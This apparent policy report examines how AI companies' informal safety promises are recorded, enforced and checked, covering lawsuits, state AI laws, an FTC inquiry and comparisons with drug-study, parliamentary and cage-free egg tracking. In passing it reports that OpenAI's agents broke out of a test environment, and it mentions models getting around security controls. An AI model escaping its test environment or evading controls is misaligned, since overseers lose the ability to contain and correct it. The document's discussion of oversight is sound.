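Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him only part of what was happening. The 2019 announcement described a company with capped profits, and Altman told him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told him either how high the cap was or that OpenAI had moved substantially all of its assets out of the nonprofit. The jury evidently thought that Musk knew enough, or should have found out.

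The same thing could happen to any recipient whose partner gradually departs from a promise. If a company gives a testing institute 14 days with one model, 10 with the next and 4 with the one after, the institute may put up with the shorter periods to preserve the relationship. By the time it decides to sue, it may be too late to sue over the earlier releases.

Musk said he would appeal. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that on 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims. No ruling on an appeal is known. The verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept or broke its promises to Musk, so a tracker should not use it as evidence for either status.

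Few recipients of informal promises have as good a chance in court as Musk did. He had given a charity millions of dollars, had kept the emails, and could afford a lawsuit that took almost two years to reach a verdict. A company that has never been a charity, such as Anthropic, has no donors who could make the same claim.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

A government can turn a promise into a duty by making it a condition of something the company wants. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to stop it. The October 2025 memorandum sets out the conditions on which California's attorney general agreed not to object. Its main terms include:

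- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the for-profit company.
- Within a year, the foundation adds a director who does not sit on the company's board.
- The foundation gives its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. The committee can require safeguards and even halt a model's release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors consider its mission and not shareholders' profits.

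The attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf, so the office does not have to show that it gave OpenAI money or lost any. It can also ask for information that OpenAI would not give to a watchdog.

In *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, campaigners who oppose it point out that even after Paul Christiano's appointment, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Those nine have to put the charity's mission first while also having duties to a company that wants to reward its investors. The campaigners also object to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, Brockman and another director held shares.

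The criticism of the deal is reasonable, but much of it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the terms. The memorandum allows most directors to sit on both boards, and the campaigners don't identify a term that the Cerebras contract breaches. Their strongest point about compliance is their doubt that the safety committee has the staff it needs. They cite the closure of several safety teams, but those teams worked for the company, and OpenAI disputes that it disbanded one of them. The committee's budget and staff list would be better evidence. Without them, the status of that term is "unknown".

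### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest AI developers in California to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies still write many of their own rules. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody outside the company has to agree to the change.

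The law also covers some informal statements. Developers may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. An executive who falsely tells a conference that the company has run every test in its framework could expose the company to a penalty.

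In September 2026, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. But the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September did not mention the tiers.

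OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. For some of the dangers, the older assessments may contain much of the information that a tier would summarise. But according to The Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission matters because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment that summer.

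The missing tiers in the safety reports are easy to verify, but it is less clear whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally without publishing them or never assigned them. If it never assigned them, it did not do what its framework says. If it did, the dispute is about whether the framework or the law required it to publish them. Only the state attorney general can bring a case for penalties, so the watchdog can't take the question to court itself.

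The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on severity. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, the maximum for the 12 violations would be $12 million. Either amount is small for a company that can sign a $20 billion contract, so a finding that it broke its own rules might matter more than the fine.

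OpenAI's defence also shows how a company can limit what the law covers by putting the minimum in the framework it publishes for SB 53 and its more ambitious promises in another. Anthropic separates its Frontier Compliance Framework from its Responsible Scaling Policy in much this way. This can be justified, since a company may be more willing to set difficult goals if missing one isn't illegal. But readers then need to know which promises a court could enforce.

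New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. A state will then learn of some incidents without having to ask, though the law doesn't give Representative Greg Casar the logs he wanted from OpenAI.

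Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and large developers must be audited annually from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to internal records could find out whether a company had assigned risk tiers without publishing them. The audits' value will depend largely on what auditors can see and how much of their findings the public can read.

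OpenAI opposed SB 53 but now wants stronger laws. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the company had called for independent assessments, alignment tests before deployment, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. This is policy advice, not a promise, but OpenAI could promise some of it now. For example, a duty to notify the government would work even if no rival accepted it.

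### The FTC inquiry and Anthropic's stock listing

On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil demands of more than 50 pages each. They ask for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies, which it did not name, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

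The demands are a way of gathering evidence before a possible lawsuit, and do not show that either company deceived anyone. But investigators would need this combination of documents to compare a company's safety claims with its practices. If marketing material told customers that staff reviewed every serious alert, internal incident records could show whether they did. Promises that customers never saw are less likely to matter to the FTC, even if they were important to a testing institute.

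The FTC's priorities also depend on who runs it. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the Trump administration's AI task force. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. State attorneys general can act independently of the FTC. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

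Anthropic's warning appeared in its S-1, the document a US company files before first selling shares to the public. The company went public on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Securities law already applied when Anthropic raised money privately, but the listing gives it many more shareholders who might sue and makes some claims easier to prove.

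Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company intended to mislead them. Anthropic also has to file regular financial reports and disclose certain major events. When executives give investors or analysts important information that isn't public, the company generally has to publish it, unless the listeners have agreed to keep it confidential. That rule could cover a private assurance to a large shareholder about the release of a major model, but it normally wouldn't cover the same assurance to a testing institute.

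The listing doesn't let shareholders sue Anthropic just for abandoning its plan to publish risk reports every three to six months. They would have to show that it misled investors, for instance by describing the plan after it had privately decided to drop it. Their case would be much stronger if Anthropic falsely reported that a model had passed a safety test and the shares fell when the truth came out. A 1% fall from the first-day value would wipe out about $17.5 billion, far more than any likely fine under SB 53, although only some of the affected investors could claim compensation.

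The listing may also make Anthropic more cautious about making promises. Securities law protects companies from liability for many predictions that come with specific warnings about what could go wrong, though not for those made in an initial public offering. Lawyers therefore have good reason to replace "we will" with "we currently intend to" and add a list of risks. Anthropic's promises about future tests may become weaker as a result, even if its statements about past tests become more reliable.

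### Promises beyond the law's reach

A company can break an informal commitment without breaking any law. Anthropic's alleged promise not to advance the capability frontier is an example. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, could try to argue that he invested because of it. But the wording was vague, Anthropic employees deny that there was a commitment, and he would have trouble showing a loss because the company is now worth over a trillion dollars. Supporters who didn't invest would have an even weaker case.

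The 2023 announcement about testing with the UK's AI Safety Institute didn't describe an exchange that would clearly make it a contract. The White House and Seoul pledges don't give the public a right to sue. SB 53 may cover part of a company's Seoul pledge if the company repeats it in the framework it publishes under that law. OpenAI's promises to Canadian ministers after the Tumbler Ridge shooting are also hard to enforce, although Canada could write similar duties into law.

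OpenAI's oral promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems is more likely to be enforceable under contract law, because it was part of a paid arrangement with Epoch AI. To enforce it, Epoch would need evidence of the exact terms and of what OpenAI did with the problems. The review process that OpenAI agreed on with Microsoft may also have been legally binding, but normally only those two companies could enforce it.

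Even a recipient with a good legal claim may decide not to sue. A testing institute that sues over four missing days of access might win some money, but the company could then refuse to give it access to the next model.

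## How do other fields keep track of promises?

Most recipients of a promise will never go to court over it, so they depend on someone to record it and later ask what happened. Regulators, parliaments and campaigners have done this for years in other fields, and in 2026 two researchers tried it with scientists' promises.

| Promise | Who records it | Deadline | Who decides whether it was kept |
|---|---|---|---|
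| Drug companies' studies after approval | The US drug regulator | A schedule for each study | The regulator |
| Indian ministers' undertakings to Parliament | The Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs | Three months, unless extended | A committee with no ministers on it |
| Food companies' pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens | Animal welfare groups | A date the company chose | The groups, largely from companies' own reports |
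| Scientists' replies to peer reviewers | A language model | The final version of the paper | A language model |

### Drug studies after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug while some questions about it are still open, such as how it affects children. The law lets the FDA require some follow-up studies. A company may also agree in writing to run a study that no law requires, which the FDA calls a "commitment". Like the White House pledge, it is voluntary, but it describes a particular study and normally comes with dates for the plan, the end of the study and the final report.

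Companies have to report on every open study each year. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* defines seven statuses:

- Pending: the study has not started and is not yet due to start.
- Ongoing: the study is on or ahead of its original schedule.
- Delayed: the study is behind its original schedule.
- Terminated: the company ended the study early and has not sent a final report.
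- Submitted: the company has sent a final report.
- Fulfilled: the FDA has told the company in writing that it met the terms.
- Released: the FDA has told the company in writing that it need not run the study, for example because the study is no longer feasible or useful.

The FDA generally judges whether a study is late by its original schedule, even if the agency has since accepted that the company needs more time. The exception is a required study in children whose deadline the FDA has formally extended.

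On 30 September 2024, 30% of the 1,636 open required studies were off schedule, compared with 20% of the 386 open commitments. The other 70% of required studies were "on schedule", but more than half of those had not started and were not yet due to start. The label is easy to misread. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) described the 70% as "submitted on time", although companies had sent final reports for only 185 of the 1,636 studies.

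Following the studies set up in a single year gives a better idea of how many get done. By September 2024, companies had fulfilled 35% of the 316 required studies from the 2018 financial year, 24% were delayed, and the FDA had released companies from 20%. Of the 100 commitments from the same year, companies had fulfilled 69%, 10% were delayed, and the FDA had released companies from 13%.

The required studies include trials in children, which often have to wait for safety results in adults, and a few studies that can only run during a public health emergency. Companies may also agree most readily to the studies that are easiest to finish. We therefore can't conclude that companies try harder when the law doesn't compel them.

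The FDA's records have not always been reliable. In 2007 Congress ordered it to conduct annual reviews of every study then open. The FDA hired a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, to check the studies at its main drug centre. The records listed 63% of them as pending, but the contractor found that only 14% were, according to the FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. For 36% of the studies, the drug company had already sent in its final report. Another 30 studies had never been entered in the database.

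The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that the centre had closed 98% of the 1,553 studies in this group by the end of 2024. That figure includes the 72% that companies had fulfilled and the 26% from which the FDA had released them. Some of the early progress came from the FDA reviewing final reports that companies had already submitted. Between the first and third reviews, the number of fulfilled studies rose from 209 to 701, while the number of final reports awaiting FDA review fell from 565 to 197.

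The FDA removes closed entries from the public database after a year, which makes a company's record harder to study. For *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, researchers had to find archived copies and then file a freedom-of-information request for 24 missing due dates.

### Ministers' assurances in India

India's Parliament tracks ministers' promises, which it calls assurances. A minister gives an assurance by promising, in answer to a question or during a debate, that the government will take further action and report back. Officials at the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs extract each assurance from the proceedings, normally within 20 working days, and send it to the responsible ministry through an online system. That ministry enters it in a register, which an official has to check every week. These rules appear in an appendix to *Review of Pending Assurances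 Pertaining to the Ministry of Consumer Affairs* (2026), a report by the Committee on Government Assurances of the Lok Sabha, the lower house.

The committees of the two houses have approved standard lists of phrases that normally count as assurances. The lists include "under consideration" and "is being looked into", according to The News Minute's *Unfulfilled promises* (2025). A minister can therefore give an assurance without intending to promise anything, but ministers can find out in advance which phrases will bind them, and the rules tell officials to use those phrases only when they mean to give an assurance. A list like this would have settled much of the argument over what Anthropic told people about the capability frontier.

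The committee that tracks ministers' promises can also read too much into their statements. In July 2021, a minister told the Lok Sabha that the government had asked for comments on proposed changes to its rules for online shopping. The committee treated this as a promise to change the rules, though someone reading only the minister's answer could fairly say that it promised nothing beyond the consultation. The ministry later asked the committee to drop the promise, pointing to other steps it had taken to protect shoppers, but the committee refused in November 2025.

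A ministry has three months to fulfil an assurance. If it needs longer, it has to ask the committee for an extension and explain the delay. If it can't fulfil the assurance, it has to ask the committee to drop it. In August 2021 ministries asked to drop 27 assurances and the committee kept pursuing six, according to its *Fifty-Third Report*. In September 2023 they asked to drop 22 and it kept pursuing seven, according to its *Ninety-Fourth Report*. The committee can release a ministry from an assurance on Parliament's behalf, whereas public AI pledges have no body that can do this for their recipients. Assurances also remain in force after an election, when a new committee recommends which ones to keep.

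Ministries often miss the three-month deadline by years. In December 2025 the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, had 699 assurances pending, 40 of them for 10 to 15 years. The Lok Sabha had 632 pending in April 2024, according to NLC Bharat's *Policy Paper on Government Assurances in Parliament* (2024). The Rajya Sabha's committee considered 247 ministry reports for the year to June 2025 and accepted that 164 of them fulfilled the assurance. Of those 164 assurances, 48 had taken up to a year, 79 between one and five years, and 37 more than five. These figures do not give a fulfilment rate because they do not include how many assurances ministers gave.

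The committee reads the reports critically. When the education ministry was supposed to say whether a university could hold student elections, it sent a long history of the discussions without answering the question, and the committee marked the assurance as only partly fulfilled. But the committee dropped another assurance, concerning 6,000 homes for migrant workers in Kashmir, when 3,120 were finished.

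A promise can stay listed as pending for reasons unrelated to whether anyone kept it, as one old case shows. In December 2012 the finance minister told the Lok Sabha that the government would call a meeting with the states about the shortage of centres where it buys rice from farmers. The food ministry sent in its report in April 2014, but the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs never presented the report to the house, despite repeated reminders. The committee still treated the assurance as pending in November 2025. By then the number of centres had risen from under 30,000 to over 50,000. The food ministry's evidence was imperfect because one of the two early meetings it cited took place four months before the minister spoke.

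### Cage-free egg pledges

More than 2,750 food companies, hotels and restaurants have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition founded by the animal welfare group The Humane League, tracks these promises. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that by July 2025, companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89% a year earlier. The 92% figure covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

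This is by far the best result in any of the four fields, but a small restaurant chain counts as much toward it as a supermarket that sells millions of eggs. The tracker also depends heavily on companies' own reports. And the 1,147 companies are fewer than half of those that made pledges, because many chose 2025 as their deadline.

Results since then have been more mixed. Most US food manufacturers that made pledges kept them, but some removed their policies and others stopped reporting, according to The Humane League (2026). *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) names Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among those that fell short. The supermarket chain Kroger also missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

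Unilever's case shows how much a verdict can depend on the region and the date. In August 2025 the alliance praised the company for its progress. In 2026 The Humane League accused it and five other companies of "walking away" in *Tell Corporate Execs*. Unilever reports that all its eggs in Europe and North America are cage-free, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7%. It has said it will end its commitment to reach 100% worldwide.

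The alliance judges silence harshly. The Humane League's *Fair and Fowl 2025* (2025) labels companies "stalling or concealing action" as "Bad Eggs". Like the Brennan Center's lowest rating, this label doesn't separate inaction from silence. A later campaign statement, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), is more careful. It lists ten companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025, and says none has confirmed doing so in Asia.

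Still, harsh labels may prompt companies to report their progress. In 2024, 85 global companies reported progress on their pledges, and 25 published a report for the first time. Some probably did so to avoid a bad label, though others may have had good news to share as their deadlines approached.

### Authors' promises in peer review

When scientists submit a paper to a conference, reviewers criticise it and the authors reply, often promising to add an experiment or explain something better. Reviewers may raise their scores because of these promises, but they rarely look at the paper again after the conference accepts it. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) checked what happened at two AI conferences, ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024.

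They gave a language model the authors' replies and the reviewers' comments and told it to copy out each promise word for word. A model then received each promise, the comment that prompted it and the final paper, and had to answer yes or no to whether the authors had made the change. A paper with two of three promised experiments could therefore get either answer.

| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
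| Papers | 7,192 | 1,050 |
| Promises found | 84,739 | 4,320 |
| Average per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Marked as fulfilled | 75.9% | 72.9% |

To test the method, Chen and Gurevych recruited native English speakers online to annotate 600 of the promises. Other people accepted these annotators' answers as correct 73% of the time, and three language models accepted them 74% to 78% of the time. So the models did about as well as people, but both disagreed with the annotators' answers in roughly a quarter of cases.

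That error rate is about as large as the share of promises marked as unfulfilled. A checker that wrongly failed a quarter of all kept promises would report 25% as unfulfilled even if the authors had kept every one. The models probably make errors in both directions, and some of the disagreement may come from annotators' mistakes, since technical papers are hard for laypeople to judge. The figure of about 25% is therefore a rough estimate, and a single verdict from the model is far too weak to support an accusation.

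Authors probably also looked more reliable because the model was instructed to count statements such as "We have added" as promises, although these describe changes the authors say they have already made. A promise may also go unfulfilled through no one's fault, as when an author runs the extra experiment, learns nothing from it and leaves it out. Chen and Gurevych would like authors to say so in the final paper.

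### What seems to raise fulfilment?

Nobody designed these systems to find out what makes people keep promises, and the evidence on that question is weak.

Legal force alone doesn't seem to be enough to keep companies on schedule. In *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025) followed 137 studies in children that the FDA had required for drugs it approved between 2015 and 2019. Companies fell behind on 65 of them. The FDA sent formal letters about nine, and companies then completed two. The other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter. But the enforcement was fairly weak, because the FDA can't fine companies over these studies and can't send a letter until the final deadline has passed. The paper also had no similar group of overdue studies without letters to compare with the nine.

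Public pressure has a better record, at least for eggs, but the law was changing at the same time. *Tactics In Practice*, by Faunalytics, a research group that supports animal advocates, points out that the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012 and that ten US states have banned such cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. These laws are mentioned there as a possible reason companies made pledges, but they could equally explain why companies kept their pledges.

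Comparing the same company in two places is more informative. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its US hotels were in line with its egg pledge in 2025, compared with none in Greater China. Marriott reports that cage-free eggs made up 91% of egg spending at the US hotels it manages and 59% at those in Greater China. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) also reports that most businesses that promised cage-free eggs there by 2025 have not kept the promise. Each hotel group made one pledge and campaigners tracked it everywhere, so making a promise and tracking it were evidently not enough. The supply of cage-free eggs, the law and customers' expectations all differ between the two countries, and these figures can't show which matters most.

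Publicity also had little visible effect in peer review. ICLR makes authors' replies public, while EMNLP keeps them private, yet their fulfilment rates were only three points apart. The two conferences differ in other ways, and such a large error rate could easily hide a real difference.

Promises to add missing experiments and comparisons made up 28% of the unfulfilled promises at ICLR and 32% at EMNLP, more than any other kind. But they were also the most common kind of promise, so authors may have kept them as reliably as easier ones, such as promises to fix typos. Chen and Gurevych do not give the share of each kind that authors kept, so we can't tell whether harder promises were broken more often.

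There is much better evidence that checking improves the record than that it makes people keep more of their promises. The FDA's contractor found hundreds of finished studies listed as not started. The FDA's old backlog shrank over 17 annual reviews, but companies would have finished many of those studies anyway, and India's committee has pursued some assurances for over a decade without success.

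Chen and Gurevych suggest an experiment in which a conference gives some authors a checklist of their own promises before the final deadline and compares them with authors who don't get one. At EMNLP, running the models cost less than three cents a paper. Chen and Gurevych also warn that authors who expect a check might make fewer promises or word them more vaguely, so the experiment would need to count promises as well as the share they keep.

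### Where AI promises differ

AI promises are harder to track for several reasons, the most obvious being secrecy. Readers can check whether a published paper contains the promised experiment, and drug companies have to send their study reports to the FDA. But if OpenAI promises not to train on a set of problems, or to give a team a fifth of its compute, the evidence stays inside the company.

There are also very few AI companies to track. One more broken pledge changes the fulfilment rate by 17 percentage points among the six signatories of the September 2026 accord, whereas it barely changes the rate among 1,147 food companies. A percentage is therefore of little use for describing the AI industry. But people tracking only six companies can read every promise closely instead of relying on a language model that is wrong a quarter of the time.

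AI also changes faster than these systems work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra, which is less time than an Indian minister has to fulfil an assurance. An annual report like the FDA's could come out after a company had already replaced the model it covered.

Finally, nobody has the general job of asking AI companies about their promises. The FDA can demand a report on every open study, although 13% of the annual reports due in the 2024 fiscal year did not arrive that year. India's committee can call senior officials to explain themselves. For AI, such powers cover only particular promises, such as OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general. A member of Congress who writes a letter may get a partial answer, as Greg Casar did.

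Egg campaigners also have no right to an answer, but they still get many companies to report. They can complain to a supermarket's customers, and their alliance has 95 member groups that can keep asking for years. Few testing institutes have that kind of leverage over an AI company.

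## What would make an AI company's promise last and open to checking?

A recipient with little leverage can still make a promise harder to forget, reinterpret or quietly drop, provided it acts while the company is making the promise. Most ways of doing this require few resources, and AI companies already use several of them, though mainly for formal policies and public pledges.

### Agreeing the terms

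The simplest mechanism is written confirmation. After a meeting, the recipient of a promise writes to the company: "You told us today that we will have access to each new model 14 days before its release. Please confirm this or correct us." If the company confirms, both sides have the same text. Nobody had such a text in the disputes over Anthropic's release policy and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

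An email asking the company to confirm a promise takes ten minutes to write, but the recipient may lose the promise by sending it, because an executive who gave an assurance over dinner may decline to repeat it in writing. The recipient is still better off learning this before turning down other work. A company can also send a friendly reply that confirms nothing, and the recipient should then plan as if there were no promise. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general is a strong form of written confirmation because both sides agreed to its terms.

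A promise also needs an owner, so that keeping it doesn't depend on someone happening to remember it. The registry should give the owner's job title, which stays useful when staff change, and name, so that people know whom to contact. The owner puts the promise on the release checklist and, before leaving or changing jobs, hands it over to a named successor and tells the recipient. A deputy takes over if the company fires the owner without warning. This takes a few hours a year. A company can defeat the purpose by choosing a junior owner whom the product team ignores, so the owner needs a say before anyone sets a launch date.

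Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer for its formal policy. According to its Transparency Hub, employees can also report possible violations of that policy through an anonymous channel. The hub describes no such channel for promises made to outsiders, so an employee who saw the company breaking one might have to use its general forum for safety concerns.

A deadline and agreed evidence keep a promise from staying open indefinitely. Anthropic gave neither in March 2025, when it responded to criticism over the missing White House pledge. It told TechCrunch that "we will add a section directly citing where our progress aligns", as quoted in All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. Anthropic restored the pledge, but as of July 2026 the page listing it still didn't link it to particular practices. The company may have added such a section and later removed it, or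 it may consider the restored entry enough. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic kept the promise, though anyone could have checked in a minute if the company had given a date and described the section.

Outsiders can help decide what counts as evidence. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* criticised the White House pledge for leaving consultation with civil society up to the companies. It argued that advocates and academics should help write the standards that make such commitments concrete. Agreeing on evidence takes time, and a company will prefer evidence that is easy to produce. For instance, a company can easily publish the date when testers got access, but the parties should also agree to record which version the testers had and whether its safeguards were on.

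### Keeping the promise in view

Anthropic's Transparency Hub is the closest any AI company is known to have come to a public registry of its promises. Anthropic said it created the hub to meet a growing number of overlapping documentation requirements in one place. The earliest archived copy of the hub dates from 19 November 2024, about a week before the press reported the launch. The hub mostly describes Anthropic's current practices by topic, whereas a registry would also give each promise a deadline, an owner and a status.

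A company's own archive offers little protection if the company wants to hide a change. The Midas Project's discovery showed why the recipient and at least one unconnected organisation should also keep copies. This work needs funding every year, and AI Lab Watch's list of commitments lapsed without it. A company can also leave its hardest promises out of the archive, so recipients need a way to submit entries themselves.

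Some evidence suggests that public scoring is useful to campaigners. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of a 2018 index that rated technology companies on users' rights. The study drew on internal documents and interviews, including some with people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements information they could use. This finding doesn't show that the index made companies behave better.

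A rule about how a promise can be changed protects people who have relied on it. For example, a company could agree to give 60 days' notice with reasons, and to follow the old terms until then. The notice should be long enough for the recipient to make other plans. The company might need to act at once in an emergency, so the rule could allow an exception that expires after 30 days unless the recipient agrees to extend it. The easiest way to evade such a rule is to call a change a "clarification", so the rule could count any edit as a change if it permits something the old text ruled out. The Seoul pledge and SB 53 already require companies to explain certain changes publicly, but neither requires advance notice.

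Regular reports help keep promises from being forgotten, because someone has to review each one by a fixed date. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months and shares them with its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It could add a page listing each promise to an outside party that had come due, with evidence of whether it was kept. Reports take staff time and can easily end up describing a company's good work in general instead of its specific promises. They are also less useful if they send readers to web pages that later change, as some answers did in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). For promises about models, a short report with each release would be more useful than a long one every year.

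### Auditors, money and control

An auditor can check records that a company won't show the public. To check OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, for instance, an auditor would need an agreed unit, logs of which projects used which chips, and a definition of the work that counts. Such an audit is expensive, and the company has to trust the auditor with secrets. The company also usually chooses and pays the auditor and decides which records to show. It would help if the recipient of the promise had to approve the auditor, and if the auditor published a list of any records the company withheld.

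The six signatories of the September 2026 accord have promised to use external auditors, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. But these audits may not cover a promise made in an email unless someone adds it to the auditor's task. Anthropic's certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, likewise gives some assurance about the company's general procedures but doesn't show that it kept a particular promise.

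Putting money at stake works when a company would otherwise gain by breaking its word. Suppose a company would earn an extra $30 million by skipping two weeks of outside testing, with a 50% chance of being caught. If being caught meant forfeiting a $40 million deposit held by a third party, its expected loss would be $20 million, so it would still profit from skipping the tests. The deposit would have to exceed $60 million to make skipping the tests unprofitable. If an auditor raised the chance of detection to 90%, a little over $33 million would be enough. An auditor therefore makes a deposit more effective, even without the power to punish anyone.

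No AI company is known to have put up such a deposit for a safety promise. The parties would probably argue about whether the company had broken its promise, and a court might refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to the likely harm. A company with a market value of over a trillion dollars might also accept losing $60 million to launch early.

It is harder for a company to break a promise and simply pay the penalty when another body has control rights over it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can elect directors and over time appoint a majority of the board. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release. Either body could act when the company breaks a promise, but neither power takes effect automatically, and its holders may be reluctant to use it. The recipient of a promise could ask for a narrower control,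 such as a rule that the company can't release a model until the testing institute confirms that it has had its promised 14 days with the model. That would give the institute a veto, so the rule would need a time limit in case the institute is slow to reply.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety measures are worthwhile for a company only if its rivals adopt them too. Suppose delaying every flagship model for two weeks of testing would cost a company $40 million if it did so alone, because customers would go to rivals, but only $5 million if every company delayed. If the company valued the reduction in risk from an industry-wide delay at $15 million, it would gain a net $10 million from a joint promise but lose heavily from making the promise alone.

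A *conditional commitment* lets a company promise anyway. The company might say, "We will delay our flagship releases for testing once these four named companies have signed the same text." The condition should be that the others have signed, because if every company waits for the others to act, none will. A group of US states has used this method in an agreement to give their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote. The agreement takes effect only once the member states hold a majority of the electoral votes, so a state can join early without changing how its electors vote.

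If a commitment takes effect only when every company signs, each company has a veto. If each of five rivals has an independent 80% chance of signing, the chance that all five sign is 33%, while the chance that at least four do is 74%. But a threshold of four could bind the signatories while their strongest competitor stays out. Companies could reduce that risk by naming one or two rivals that must be among the signatories.

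The text also has to name someone who will announce when the condition is met, and specify what happens if a signatory later breaks its promise. Letting the other signatories withdraw would spare honest companies the disadvantage of keeping a promise that a rival has broken, but it would also give any company that wants to leave a reason to accuse a rival of cheating. A neutral body could investigate the accusation first, with the promise staying in force in the meantime. Agreements between competitors to delay products can also raise problems under competition law, so companies would need legal advice or a government to convene them.

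A vague condition lets a company sound willing to act without having to. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Float Global AI Slowdown in Strategy Posts*, gentic news reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised the idea of slowing AI development through global coordination, but by methods nobody had yet identified. If that summary is fair, nobody could tell when the condition had been met, so neither company made a conditional commitment. The stricter measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy are closer to one, because they describe what companies should do. Anthropic could turn them into a conditional commitment by naming the rivals that would have to sign before it was bound to follow them.

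The argument for joint promises also applies outside safety testing. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) concludes that sector-wide commitments look more promising than a single company's for limiting AI's environmental harm, because even a large company has a limited effect alone.

### Proving a confidential promise

Some promises can't go in a public registry, because they reveal an unreleased model or a security measure. A company can still fix the wording by publishing a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the fingerprint to the text. The method has five steps:

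1. The company and the recipient agree on the final text, including their names, the date and the terms, and both sign it.
2. The company adds a long string of random characters, called a *salt*, to the end of the text.
3. It runs the combined text through a hash function such as SHA3-512, which gives a fingerprint of 128 characters.
4. It publishes the fingerprint in a place where it can't alter the date. Both sides keep an exact copy of the text and the salt.
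5. If a dispute arises, either side reveals the text and the salt. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and see whether the result matches the published fingerprint.

The salt prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected that the promise was a standard letter offering some number of days of access could calculate the fingerprint for every number from 1 to 60 and see which matched. With a random 256-bit salt, the rival would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for each version of the letter, which is far beyond any computer.

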